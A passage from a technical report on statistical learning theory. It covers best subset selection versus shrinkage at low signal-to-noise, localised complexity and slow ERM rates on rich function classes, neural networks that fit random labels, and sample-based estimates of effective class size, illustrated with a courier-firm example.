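Mazumder, Radchenko and Dedieu (2017), in *Subset Selection with Shrinkage*, argue that best subset selection does poorly at low SNR because it searches aggressively and does not shrink the weights of the variables it selects. The effect of the search is clearest when there is no signal. Every variable's true weight is then zero, so the error of a fitted predictor on the sample inputs is the size of its predictions. Least squares fits the sample best on the subset where these predictions are largest, so ERM chooses the subset with the largest error.

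Shrinkage would help even if ERM found the right subset, because the least-squares weights vary too much when there is a lot of noise. *Ridge regression* penalises the squared weights and uses every variable, so it shrinks the weights without searching for a subset. In an example with 40 records, 60 variables and five weights of 1, ridge regression predicted best at an SNR of 0.5. Best subset selection predicted best at high SNR.

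Mazumder and colleagues keep the limit of $k$ variables but add a penalty on the size of the weights. With a penalty on absolute weights, the squared prediction error, summed over the sample, is at most of order $\sigma\sqrt{\log d}\,\sum_j|\beta_j|$ with high probability, where the $\beta_j$ are the true weights. The usual bound for best subset selection, of order $\sigma^2k\log(d/k)$, remains large when the weights are small and grows as the firm allows more variables. They also show that the actual error of best subset selection exceeds that of the penalised method by at least order $\sigma^2k\log d$ when the sum of the absolute weights is below a constant times $\sigma\sqrt{k\log d}$ and the useless variables are not too strongly correlated.

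Standard worst-case theory does not capture this difference. Under it, best subset selection and the lasso are equally good because the worst case over all possible weights has a strong signal. Ghosh, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Signal-to-noise ratio aware minimax analysis of sparse linear regression*, therefore limit the size of the weights. Let $\mu = \beta\sqrt n/\sigma$, where $\beta$ is the typical size of a nonzero weight, so that $\mu$ measures this size relative to the error in estimating the weight. They let $d/s$ grow and assume many more records than $s\log d$.

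If $\mu$ is much larger than $\sqrt{\log(d/s)}$, the classical worst-case error holds. If $\mu$ is much smaller, no method has a lower worst-case error, to leading order, than predicting zero, and the error of best subset selection exceeds that of predicting zero by a factor that grows without limit. This boundary agrees with the all-or-nothing formula, since $n = n^*$ becomes $\mu = \sqrt{2\log(d/s)}$ when the total signal is weak. For ten variables out of 1,000, this gives $\mu$ of about 3.

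For very small $\mu$, Ghosh and colleagues prove that ridge regression is optimal to the next order of accuracy, but it reduces the error of predicting zero by a fraction of only about $s\mu^2/d$. With ten variables out of 1,000 and $\mu = 0.5$, that is a quarter of one percent. Best subset selection does far worse than either. In units of the error variance of a single weight, predicting zero has a total squared error of at most 2.5, while best subset selection has an error of about 84 when all the weights are zero. For somewhat larger $\mu$, still below the boundary, ridge regression is no longer optimal, and a method that also penalises the absolute values of the weights comes close to the best possible error.

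## Very large classes and neural networks

Best subset selection searches a huge number of classes, but each is small and linear. Many methods choose from far richer classes, such as all smooth functions of several features or all functions a neural network can compute. For the richest of these, the localised bound is no better than the classical one, and ERM can learn more slowly than other methods.

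### Covering numbers

The *covering number* $N(\varepsilon)$ of a class is the smallest number of balls of radius $\varepsilon$ that cover it, where the distance between two predictors is the root-mean-square difference between their predictions. For linear functions of $d$ features with bounded weights, $\log N(\varepsilon)$ grows like $d\log(1/\varepsilon)$. For richer classes it often grows like $\varepsilon^{-p}$, where a larger *entropy exponent* $p$ means a richer class. Functions of $d$ features that change at a bounded rate have $p = d$, and functions with $\beta$ bounded derivatives have $p = d/\beta$. The kernel class with eigenvalues $1/i^2$ has $p = 1$.

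Covering numbers bound the local complexity through *chaining*. Approximate each member by the nearest centre of a coarse cover, then by the nearest centre of a cover with half the radius, and so on. By Massart's lemma, the step at scale $\varepsilon$ adds about $\varepsilon\sqrt{\log N(\varepsilon)/n}$ to the complexity. Adding up the steps for the members within a distance $\sqrt r$ of $f^*$ gives, without constants and for $p < 2$,

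$$\psi(r) = \frac{1}{\sqrt n}\int_0^{\sqrt r}\varepsilon^{-p/2}\,d\varepsilon \;\approx\; \frac{r^{1/2-p/4}}{\sqrt n}.$$

Under squared error and with a convex class, the variance condition holds, and the fixed point of $\psi$ sets the rate. Solving $\psi(r) = r$ gives

$$r^* = n^{-2/(2+p)}.$$

For $p = 1$ this rate is $n^{-2/3}$, the same as for the kernel class. Koltchinskii's $o(n^{-1/2})$ rate for shrinking near-best sets holds on every Donsker class, which roughly means $p < 2$. He calls such rates typical, although they had surprised researchers in classification a few years earlier.

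No other method has a better worst-case rate. To single out one of $N(\varepsilon)$ centres, a learner needs about $\log N(\varepsilon)$ units of information. If the noise has variance 1, $n$ records supply about $n\varepsilon^2$ units about a difference of size $\varepsilon$. The smallest achievable error therefore solves

$$n\varepsilon^2 = \log N(\varepsilon),$$

an equation that Rakhlin, Sridharan and Tsybakov (2013), in *Empirical entropy, minimax regret and minimax risk*, trace to work by Lucien Le Cam, Lucien Birgé and others. Its solution is $\varepsilon^2 = n^{-2/(2+p)}$, for small and large $p$ alike.

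### Above an exponent of 2

When $p$ is greater than 2, the integral in $\psi$ diverges at small scales, so the chain has to stop at some scale $\delta$. Two members within $\delta$ of each other differ by at most about $\delta$ in their correlation with the random signs. The bound becomes

$$\delta + \frac{1}{\sqrt n}\int_\delta^{\sqrt r}\varepsilon^{-p/2}\,d\varepsilon \;\approx\; \delta + \frac{\delta^{1-p/2}}{\sqrt n}.$$

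It is smallest at $\delta \approx n^{-1/p}$, where it is also of order $n^{-1/p}$. The radius $r$ has dropped out. Most of the complexity now comes from the finest scales, and the covering numbers allow a small neighbourhood of $f^*$ to have as much fine detail as the whole class. The bound on ERM's excess risk is therefore $n^{-1/p}$ with or without localisation. The table shows the rates at a million records, ignoring constants:

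| Entropy exponent $p$ | Classical bound for ERM | Localised bound for ERM | Best possible method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| 1.5 | 0.001 | 0.0004 | 0.0004 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.004 |
| 4 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.10 |

At $p = 4$, the best method reaches an excess risk of 0.01 with a million records, while the bound for ERM falls to 0.01 only with a hundred million.

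### Two classes where ERM is slow and one where it is not

In 1993 Birgé and Massart constructed a class on which ERM has an error of $n^{-1/p}$, up to logarithmic factors. According to Han's *Set structured global empirical risk minimizers are rate optimal in general dimensions* (2019), they started from functions on $[0,1]$ with smoothness $\beta < 1/2$, meaning that the values at $x$ and $y$ differ by at most $|x-y|^\beta$. Here $p = 1/\beta$.

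A simpler class, made for a single sample size, shows how this can happen. Take $\beta = 1/4$, so that $p = 4$, and a million evenly spaced inputs whose outcomes are pure standard Gaussian noise. The class contains the constant 0, which is the best member, and every function of smoothness $1/4$ with values between 0.12 and 0.15. Neighbouring inputs are $10^{-6}$ apart, so the smoothness condition lets a function's values at them differ by up to 0.032. One member therefore equals 0.15 wherever the noise is positive and 0.12 wherever it is negative. Its correlation with the noise lowers its empirical risk by about 0.024, while its distance from zero raises it by only about 0.018. ERM therefore selects a function of this kind over the constant 0, with an excess risk of about 0.018. A method that used the average outcome, which is almost certainly within 0.005 of zero, would choose the constant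 0.

ERM is also slow on a class that statisticians use in practice, the convex functions of $d$ features with bounded slope, for which $p = d/2$. *On the Minimal Error of Empirical Risk Minimization* (Kur and Rakhlin, 2021) cites a proof that the worst-case error of ERM on this class is of order $n^{-2/d}$, up to logarithms, when there are five or more features. With eight features $p$ is 4, so the row for $p = 4$ shows what ERM and the best method achieve.

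Suppose instead that the courier firm assumes only that delivery time never falls when distance, weight or the number of stops increases. For $d \ge 3$ evenly spread features, the bounded non-decreasing functions have $p = 2(d-1)$, so with three features $p$ is again 4. But here ERM attains the best rate, $n^{-1/3}$, up to logarithms. A non-decreasing function is a weighted average of functions that equal 1 on a set and 0 elsewhere. Two such functions at distance $\delta$ differ only on a fraction $\delta^2$ of inputs, so replacing one with the other changes the correlation with the signs by about $\delta^2$, whereas the general argument allowed a change of $\delta$. The bound becomes $\delta^2 + \delta^{1-p/2}/\sqrt n$, and its minimum is of order $n^{-2/(2+p)}$. Han proves that ERM attains the best rate on several kinds of class with this structure. This calculation does not use localisation,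 because the complexity of the whole class is already small enough.

When ERM is slow on a convex class, the cause is bias. Kur, Putterman and Rakhlin (2023), in *On the Variance, Admissibility, and Stability of Empirical Risk Minimization*, split its squared error into variance, which measures how much the fitted function changes from sample to sample, and squared bias, the squared distance between the average fitted function and the target. For fixed inputs and Gaussian noise, they show that the variance never exceeds the best possible rate by more than a constant factor. In the example with eight features, variance therefore contributes at most about 0.01 to the total error of 0.03, again ignoring constants. The rest is bias, which averaging the fits from many samples would not remove. They also give a short proof of Sourav Chatterjee's result that, for every other method, the class contains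 a target on which ERM does at least as well, up to a constant.

### The whole class sets a minimum error

These rates describe the hardest target in the class, whereas Kur and Rakhlin study how well ERM can do on the easiest one. They assume a convex class with predictions between $-1$ and 1, a target $f_0$ in the class and standard Gaussian noise. Let $W$ be the *Gaussian complexity* of the class, which is its Rademacher complexity with Gaussian variables in place of the random signs.

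Suppose first that the inputs are fixed, and that we measure the error at those same inputs. Then for every target, however simple,

$$\mathbb{E}\,\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big(\hat f(x_i)-f_0(x_i)\big)^2 \;\ge\; \frac{1}{64}\Big(W-\frac Cn\Big)^2,$$

where $C$ is a constant. The worst-case error is at most $2W$, so the complexity of the whole class bounds ERM's error from both sides.

To see why, let $g$ be the member that correlates best with the noise in the sample. Because the class is convex, it contains every function on the line segment from $f_0$ to $g$. When we move a fraction $\lambda$ of the way to $g$, the better fit to the noise lowers the empirical risk by about $2\lambda W$, and the distance from $f_0$ raises it by at most $4\lambda^2$. A small enough step therefore always lowers the empirical risk.

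The proof then shows that ERM lies at a distance of order $W$ from $f_0$. Write $h = \hat f - f_0$. Since $\hat f$ minimises the empirical risk over a convex class, moving from $\hat f$ towards $g$ cannot lower that risk. Hence the average product of $h$ and $g - f_0$ over the sample is at least $W$ minus the correlation of $h$ with the noise. If that correlation is at least $W/2$, then the root-mean-square size of $h$ is at least about $W/2$. Otherwise the average product is at least $W/2$, and because $g - f_0$ never exceeds 2, the size of $h$ is at least $W/4$.

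For $p < 2$ this minimum matters little, because $W$ is of order $1/\sqrt n$ and the minimum error is therefore of order $1/n$, the rate of a linear class. For $p > 2$ the minimum is at least of order $n^{-4/(2+p)}$ and can be as large as $n^{-2/p}$. For example, in convex regression with eight features and a million records, ERM has an error of about 0.001 when the target is a single linear function. This is much smaller than its worst-case error of 0.03, but a thousand times larger than $1/n$.

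The fixed point of Bartlett, Bousquet and Mendelson has a similar minimum, $(BR)^2$, where $R$ is the complexity of the whole class. For a finite class with a gap, that minimum was an artefact of the proof, because the star-hull adds shrunken copies of distant members to the class. But a convex class already contains those copies, and ERM can choose them.

### When new inputs differ from the sample

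With random inputs, the error on new inputs is what matters, and ERM can sometimes fit noise at the sampled inputs without adding much error elsewhere. Kur and Rakhlin give an example with a target of zero and inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1. With a million records, the class lets ERM use a million spikes, each 0.1 high and about $3\times10^{-8}$ wide. ERM puts a spike at nearly every record, pointing up or down to match the sign of the noise. Its mean squared error at the sampled inputs is about 0.01, which is of order $W^2$. But the spikes cover only about 3% of all inputs, so the error on new inputs is about 0.0003.

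Their theorem shows that ERM can escape the minimum only in a similar way. Let $t$ be the largest distance at which the members within $t$ of $f_0$, measured over all inputs, have a Gaussian complexity of at most a small fixed fraction of $W$. For large enough $n$, the expected squared error of ERM is then at least

$$c\,\min\{W^2,\ t^2\}$$

for a constant $c$. An error far below $W^2$ therefore requires a very small $t$, which means that even a small neighbourhood of the target is nearly as rich as the whole class. In the example, all the functions made of a million spikes lie within 0.02 of zero. The condition is necessary but does not guarantee a small error.

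The proof assumes that ERM usually stays within $t$ of $f_0$, where $t$ is small compared with $W$. This neighbourhood is simple, so no function in it correlates with the noise by more than a small fraction of $W$. By the argument for fixed inputs, the average product of $h$ and $g-f_0$ over the sample must then be at least about $W/2$. Because the neighbourhood is simple, this average is also close to its expected value, which is at most $2t$. So $t$ must be at least of order $W$, which contradicts the assumption.

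Kur and Rakhlin write that this finding at first seemed counter-intuitive to them. When the rest of a convex class is much richer than the neighbourhood of a target, the functions outside the neighbourhood draw ERM away from the target, so a simple neighbourhood does not necessarily make the target easier to learn. The claim that only the local size of a class matters is safe for convex classes with $p < 2$, where this pull is of order $1/\sqrt n$ in distance and $1/n$ in risk. It can fail for richer classes, and collecting more records does not remove the effect, because $W^2$ shrinks more slowly than $1/n$.

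### Networks that can fit random labels

In 2017 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues trained image-recognition networks on photographs with randomly assigned labels. The networks fitted these labels, although networks of the same design predict new photographs well after training on the correct labels. In a yes-or-no problem, the classical bound $2R_n$ on the excess risk is 1 for a class that can fit every labelling of the sample, so it gives no information. Bounds based on the VC dimension are often uninformative too. Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin recall that the VC dimension of common networks is at least of the order of the number of parameters, which is often far larger than the number of training examples.

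El Hanchi and colleagues suggest that localisation may help explain the experiments. The last layer of a network is a linear predictor, and the layers before it act as a feature map. In their theorems on learned feature maps, the size of the collection of candidate maps gradually stops affecting the excess risk as the data rule out bad maps. If the same happened in networks, the ability to fit random labels would come from parts of the class that real data quickly rule out. They describe this as the most tantalising aspect of their results, but add that a formal connection is "beyond what we achieved here".

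Their finite-sample theorem cannot establish the connection for networks that fit noisy data perfectly. Under its conditions, fitting the weights of the chosen map lowers its empirical risk by at most $G_n^2(\hat t)/n$, and the bound on the excess risk is $4G_n^2(\hat t)/n$. When the loss is half the squared error and the noise has variance $\sigma^2$, the best predictor has an empirical risk of about $\sigma^2/2$. ERM can therefore reach zero empirical risk only if $G_n^2(\hat t)/n$ is at least about $\sigma^2/2$, which makes the bound at least about $2\sigma^2$, four times the risk of the best predictor.

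Other standard bounds have a similar problem. Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin point out that many of them use nothing about the distribution of the inputs, so they must also hold when the inputs are fixed. With fixed inputs, a predictor that reproduces the noisy outcomes exactly is wrong by the noise itself, so its excess risk equals the noise level. Such a bound on its excess risk can therefore never fall below that level, however many records there are. This argument does not apply to Kur and Rakhlin's result, which uses the distribution of the inputs. Classes that can fit any outcomes while staying close to the target satisfy its condition, but the condition alone does not explain why a particular network predicts well.

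A theorem that holds for every empirical risk minimiser cannot explain why a network that can fit any labels does well on new data. Suppose that a network can fit any labels on 60,000 photographs, 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. Then some setting of its weights labels all the training photographs correctly and all the test photographs wrongly. That setting has zero empirical risk, so ERM may return it. The localisation results in this report, including those on feature maps, hold for whichever minimiser ERM returns, so for such a network they either do not apply or give bounds too large to explain its success.

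Training evidently does not produce such a setting. For linear least squares with more weights than records, gradient descent started from zero converges to the smallest-norm weights that fit the data exactly. Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin conjecture that training has a similar effect in deep networks. They suggest that the trained network is the sum of a simple part, which predicts well and which classical theory can handle, and a spiky part, which fits the noise and does little harm on new inputs. They describe exact conditions for this in linear regression with well-behaved features. The features must vary strongly in only a few directions, which carry the prediction, and weakly in very many others, which absorb the noise. Localisation might explain the accuracy of the simple part, but a proof would also have to show that training produces this split.

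### What fast rates for networks assume

Recent theory obtains fast rates for neural networks by excluding most of these difficulties. *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (Jiao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reviews proofs that separate three errors: approximation error from the limits of the network class, statistical error from the finite sample, and optimisation error from training that stops short of the lowest empirical risk. Its fast-rate theorem for regression assumes exact ERM, so the optimisation error is zero. The theorem also assumes bounded noise, network outputs clipped to a fixed range, and a target with $\beta \ge 1$ bounded derivatives. Depth is constant, and width grows with the sample size at a prescribed rate. The expected squared error is then of order $n^{-2\beta/(2\beta+d)}$, up to logarithmic factors.

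For $\beta = 1$ and four features, this is the best possible rate for $p = 4$, about 0.01 at a million records. A proof without the variance condition gives about 0.03. ERM avoids the slow rate for $p > 2$ here because it searches a class of networks whose size suits the sample, rather than all smooth functions. These networks have a width of about 100, so about 10,000 weights per layer, and far too few weights in total to fit random labels on a million records.

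The variance condition holds easily in this setting because the outcomes and predictions are bounded and the comparison is with the true regression function. Its constant depends only on the range. But the complexity term in the bound is still the logarithm of the covering number of the entire network class, divided by $n$. Jiao and colleagues note that neither of the usual ways to bound this number, through the pseudodimension or a cover of the weights, guarantees that the complexity shrinks near the target. These proofs use localisation to replace $1/\sqrt n$ with $1/n$, but the rate still depends on the global size of the network.

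Other analyses limit the size of the weights instead of their number, which allows networks of any width, but the ones in the review still assume exact ERM. To include training, Jiao and colleagues analyse gradient descent that keeps the weights within set limits, using *parallel networks*, which are weighted sums of many independent subnetworks. The proof compares the trained network with one constructed to approximate the target, so it does not need the empirical risk minimiser. They list making such proofs less dependent on particular architectures and training constraints as an open problem.

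## Telling from the data how large the class effectively is

Suppose the courier firm wants to know whether its 10,000 records are enough to be past the burn-in. The localised bounds depend on quantities it cannot observe: the best member $f^*$, distances between predictors under $P$, and complexities averaged over all possible samples.

The firm can at least measure the global complexity. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026), a textbook, notes that the complexity of the actual sample, with the records fixed and only the signs random, can replace the expected complexity if the bound is loosened slightly. For yes-or-no classifiers, this empirical complexity is one half minus the average error of ERM when coin tosses replace the labels. On 10,000 different distances, the best-fitting threshold gets about 49.2% of the coin tosses wrong, so the complexity is 0.008. This gives a classical bound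 of 0.016 on the expected excess risk, compared with 0.043 from Massart's lemma.

### Replacing $f^*$ with the ERM choice

Localising this measurement requires a centre and a radius that the firm can compute. Theorem 5.4 of Bartlett and colleagues makes three substitutions. The ERM choice $\hat f$ replaces $f^*$ as the centre, distances on the sample replace distances under $P$, and an average over random signs alone, written $\mathbb{E}_\sigma$, replaces the full expectation. The function whose fixed point sets the bound becomes

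$$\hat\psi_n(r) = c_1\,\mathbb{E}_\sigma \sup_{f\in F:\ P_n(f-\hat f)^2\le c_3r}\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma_if(X_i) + \frac{c_2x}{n}.$$

Let $\hat r^*$ be its fixed point. The bound of Corollary 5.3 on ERM's excess risk still holds with $\hat r^*$ in place of $r^*$, with probability at least $1-4e^{-x}$. The constants $c_1$, $c_2$ and $c_3$ depend only on $B$ and $L$. The theorem keeps the three conditions of Corollary 5.3, so the firm must know $B$ and $L$. It also requires the class to be convex.

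The proof shows that the computed function $\hat\psi_n$ is large enough. The original corollary places $\hat f$ within a known distance of $f^*$ under $P$. For any $r$ above the fixed point, functions within squared distance $r$ of each other under $P$ are within $2r$ on the sample, so $\hat f$ is also close to $f^*$ on the sample. By the triangle inequality, a somewhat wider ball around $\hat f$ then contains every member of the class near $f^*$. The complexity measured on a single sample is also close to its average over samples. Each of these steps can fail with a small probability. Convexity ensures that $\hat\psi_n$ is sub-root whatever $\hat f$ is, so the fixed point is unique and the usual iteration finds it.

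An earlier method by Gábor Lugosi and Marten Wegkamp also centred the complexity on $\hat f$, but it kept every member of the class whose empirical risk was at most 16 times that of $\hat f$, plus a small margin. If $\hat f$ misclassifies 20% of parcels, this threshold exceeds 100%, so the method keeps the whole class at every sample size.

Theorem 5.4 holds for every $n$, but its bound is too large to be useful when the sample is too small. For squared error with $L=2$ and $B=1$, the constants are $c_1=80$, $c_2=124$ and $c_3\approx2{,}826$. At 95% confidence, the term $c_2x/n$ alone keeps the bound above 1 until the firm has about 383,000 records, even if the class contains a single predictor. Bartlett and colleagues also compare the estimated and true fixed points for general classes of bounded functions. When $B$ is at most 10 and the true fixed point is not too close to $1/n$, the estimate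 is between 1 and 3,969 times the true value. Using sample quantities preserves the rate but makes the constants much worse.

### Reading the size off a Gram matrix

For the unit ball of a kernel, the firm doesn't need to simulate any signs. The normalised *Gram matrix* has entries $k(X_i,X_j)/n$, one for each pair of records. Its eigenvalues $\hat\lambda_1\ge\hat\lambda_2\ge\dots$ replace the unknown eigenvalues under $P$:

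$$\mathbb{E}_\sigma\sup_{f\in F:\ P_nf^2\le r}\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma_if(X_i) \le \sqrt{\frac2n\sum_{i=1}^n\min(r,\hat\lambda_i)}.$$

Solving for the fixed point gives, up to a constant that depends on $L$ and $B$, an excess risk of at most

$$\min_{0\le h\le n}\Big(\frac hn+\sqrt{\frac1n\sum_{i>h}\hat\lambda_i}\Big)$$

plus a confidence term of order $1/n$. The formula treats $h$ directions as free parameters that cost $1/n$ each, and charges the slow rate for all the others together.

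Suppose the firm scales its delivery times to lie between $-1/2$ and $1/2$ and uses a kernel with $k(x,x)=1/4$, which keeps the predictions in the same range. The eigenvalues then add up to $1/4$. If they fall in proportion to $1/i^2$, the minimum at 10,000 records is 0.0021, at $h=7$. At $h=0$, which ignores the structure of the class, the expression is 0.005. This calculation doesn't use the delivery times, because the effective size of a kernel class depends only on the inputs.

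With the constants of Theorem 5.4 included, however, the guarantee falls below 1 only at about six billion records, while the classical bound is 0.02 at 10,000 records. Bartlett and colleagues suggest using the eigenvalue formula as a heuristic for choosing a kernel. This use is safer because a constant shared by all the kernels does not change their ranking.

### Refitting noisy labels

Theorem 5.4 does not cover classes of yes-or-no classifiers, because they are not convex. Bartlett and colleagues can still compute a local complexity for the classification losses. Among classifiers that misjudge at most a fraction $b$ of the real labels, this complexity is one half minus the lowest average error on labels drawn by coin toss. ERM on the coin-toss labels gives the global complexity in the same way, but without the limit on real-label errors.

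To handle the constraint, they add $\mu$ times the error on the real labels to the error on the coin tosses. Minimising the sum is ordinary ERM with weighted records. With $\mu=0.5$, a record whose coin matches its real label gets weight 1.5, and any other record gets weight 0.5 and the coin's label. Every $\mu\ge0$ gives a valid upper bound on the local complexity, so the firm can try a grid of values, repeat the fit for several sets of coin tosses and keep the best bound.

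The result localises around zero loss rather than around $f^*$, so, as in the original argument, the bound on the excess risk keeps the slow rate when the best threshold makes many mistakes. A fast rate needs the noise margin $h$, which must hold for every parcel, and the sample cannot confirm that it does. For example, if the labels are fair coin tosses within a band of distances that contains one parcel in 100,000, a sample of 10,000 records will contain no parcels from that band about nine times out of ten.

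### Two classes that look the same on every sample

*On the Optimality of Sample-Based Estimates* (Bartlett, Mendelson and Philips, 2010) shows that there is a limit to how far a cleverer calculation can avoid these losses. The paper's algorithm uses only a thin shell of members whose empirical excess risk is close to $r$, instead of a whole ball, and finds the fixed point by repeated halving. It needs the loss differences on the sample, which the firm can compute directly only if it knows the losses of $f^*$, for instance because $f^*$ makes no errors.

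Even with that knowledge, the fixed point can be far above the true excess risk. An earlier example of this gap used a different class for each sample size. The 2010 paper gives a single class for which the fixed point stays at $1/4$ for all $n\ge5$, while the excess risk of ERM falls like $1/n$.

A second construction shows that no other calculation on the sample values can close the gap. Inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and each function stands for the loss difference between some member and $f^*$. For every whole number $k$, cut the range into $k^2+3k$ equal intervals. Both classes contain functions that equal $-1$ on $k$ of these intervals, and they differ on the rest:

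- In the first class, the function is 1 on $2k$ intervals and 0 on $k^2$, so its mean is $1/(k+3)$.
- In the second class, it is 1 on $k^2+k$ intervals and 0 on $k$, so its mean is $k/(k+3)$.

For any $n$ different inputs, we can choose $k$ so large that each falls in its own interval. Both classes can then produce every pattern of $-1$, 0 and 1 on these inputs, so the firm cannot use the values on the sample to tell the classes apart. Both also satisfy the variance condition, with constants 3 and 4.

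ERM picks a function that equals $-1$ on every record, so it appears to beat $f^*$ everywhere. With 1,000 records, this almost always requires $k$ to be close to 1,000 or larger. The excess risk is then about 0.001 or less in the first class and at least about 0.997 in the second. An honest estimate must allow for the second class, so it must be large even when the first class is the true one.

The firm has the function $\hat f$ itself, not just its values on the sample. Bartlett, Mendelson and Philips point out that this would reveal which of the two classes $\hat f$ came from. They then consider a family of classes in which each $k$ may be of either type. Seeing $\hat f$ reveals the type for only one $k$, so the firm still does not know how fast ERM will improve with more data. The construction relies on classes whose functions become richer as $k$ grows, and it does not rule out good estimates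 for the classes people normally use.

### Discarding members before correcting for the rest

We can learn much more from the sample about the effective size of a finite class. *Locally Simultaneous Inference* (Zrnic and Fithian, 2024) addresses a common problem in statistics, in which a researcher picks the winner among many candidates and wants a confidence interval for its true value. The standard remedy widens the interval to cover all $M$ candidates at once. Zrnic and Fithian's method first discards the candidates that clearly had no chance of winning and corrects only for those that remain.

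The method splits the tolerated error probability $\alpha$ into $\nu$ for discarding and $\alpha-\nu$ for the interval. For losses between 0 and 1, let $w=\sqrt{\log(2M/\nu)/(2n)}$. The firm keeps the members whose empirical risk is within $4w$ of the lowest. If $K$ remain, then with probability at least $1-\alpha$, the risk of the ERM choice is within

$$\sqrt{\frac{\log\big(2K/(\alpha-\nu)\big)}{2n}}$$

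of its empirical risk.

The firm can use the same data twice because the proof applies the union bound to a fixed set of members that doesn't depend on the records. This set contains every member that could win on some sample in which all empirical risks are within $w$ of the true risks. It depends on $P$, and the firm never sees it. With probability at least $1-\nu$, all empirical risks on the real sample are also within $w$ of the true risks. The fixed set then contains the winner, and the $4w$ rule keeps the whole set, so the firm corrects for at least as many members as necessary.

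Of the million forecasting programs from before, ten have an excess risk of 0.05, another 990 have 0.10 and the rest have 0.30. Let $\alpha=0.05$ and $\nu=0.005$, which is one-tenth of $\alpha$, the share Zrnic and Fithian use in their experiments.

| Records | Cut-off $4w$ | Programs kept | Margin, all programs | Margin, kept programs | Margin, no correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.126 | about 1,000 | 0.030 | 0.023 | 0.014 |
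| 40,000 | 0.063 | 11 | 0.015 | 0.0088 | 0.0068 |
| 100,000 | 0.040 | 1 | 0.0094 | 0.0044 | 0.0043 |

The third column gives an effective class size that the firm can compute from its own data. A larger $\nu$ discards more programs but leaves less probability for the interval. A refined version of the method never gives a wider interval than the full correction.

The sample can also be used to confirm that ERM has found the best program. If every empirical risk is within $w$ of the true risk, ERM's choice is the best program whenever its empirical risk is more than $2w$ below that of every other program. With the whole 5% error probability allotted to this test, confirming a gap of 0.05 takes about 14,000 records, or somewhat more when noise shrinks the observed lead. ERM already picks the right program with 99% probability at about 5,500 records. So for a finite class with a gap, the data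 can show that the burn-in has passed, but only after more records than the burn-in itself requires.

For general classes, Zrnic and Fithian replace the count $M$ with any bound $\mathrm{Gap}_n(F)$ on the expected largest deviation between risk and empirical risk, such as $2R_n$. They keep the set $\hat F$ of members whose empirical risk exceeds the lowest by at most $4\,\mathrm{Gap}_n(F)+4\sqrt{2\log(1/\nu)/n}$. With probability at least $1-\alpha$,

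$$P\ell_{\hat f}\le P_n\ell_{\hat f}+\mathrm{Gap}_n(\hat F)+\sqrt{\frac{2\log(1/(\alpha-\nu))}{n}}.$$

This needs no variance condition, but the last term always shrinks at the slow rate. In the earlier example, the probability of lateness rises smoothly through one half at 400 km. With 10,000 records, $\hat F$ contains nearly every threshold up to about 890 km. With a million, it contains only those between about 244 and 556 km. Restricting the class to these thresholds lowers the complexity term from 0.0016 to 0.0009, but the last term is still 0.0025. The guarantee also holds only if the firm fixes its selection rule in advance, whereas a full correction covers any choice, including one made after looking at the data.

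### What the firm can compute and what it must assume

The risk bounds in the previous part concern the risk of $\hat f$. To bound the *excess* risk, the firm also needs to know how good the best member of the class, $f^*$, is. Wu and Yang (2026), in *Non-Asymptotic Estimates of the Minimal Risk in Statistical Learning*, show that a lower bound on the best risk is easy to obtain. The lowest empirical risk in the class is at most the empirical risk of $f^*$, which is close to its true risk because $f^*$ is a fixed predictor. With high confidence, the lowest empirical risk minus a margin of order $1/\sqrt n$ is therefore a lower bound on the best risk, whatever the number of parameters. They use this bound to detect that a class is too poor for its task. The matching upper bound still needs a sample much larger than the dimension of the class.

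The training error and the error on fresh records together bound the excess risk. Suppose that ERM misclassifies 19.9% of 10,000 training records and 20.3% of 10,000 new ones. By Hoeffding's inequality, with 97.5% confidence each, the risk of $\hat f$ is at most 0.203 + 0.0136 and the best risk in the class is at least 0.199 − 0.0136. The excess risk is thus at most about 0.031 with 95% confidence, whether the class contains a thousand thresholds or infinitely many. For a neural network that fits its training labels perfectly, the lower bound on the best risk is no better than zero, so the bound on the excess risk is just the test error plus a margin.

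Both margins shrink like $1/\sqrt n$, so this check cannot confirm that an excess risk has reached 0.0003. Comparing two named predictors on the same records would be far more precise, because their losses mostly agree, but the firm does not know which predictor is $f^*$. To claim a fast rate, it needs knowledge from outside the data. For squared error, it must know that the class is convex and have a limit on the errors. For classification, it must know that a noise margin holds and that the class contains the Bayes classifier. It must also know something about the complexity near $f^*$, which often comes from theory rather than measurement. Van der Laan tabulates critical radii by type of function class, so an analyst who trusts the choice of class can look up the rate without estimating a fixed point.
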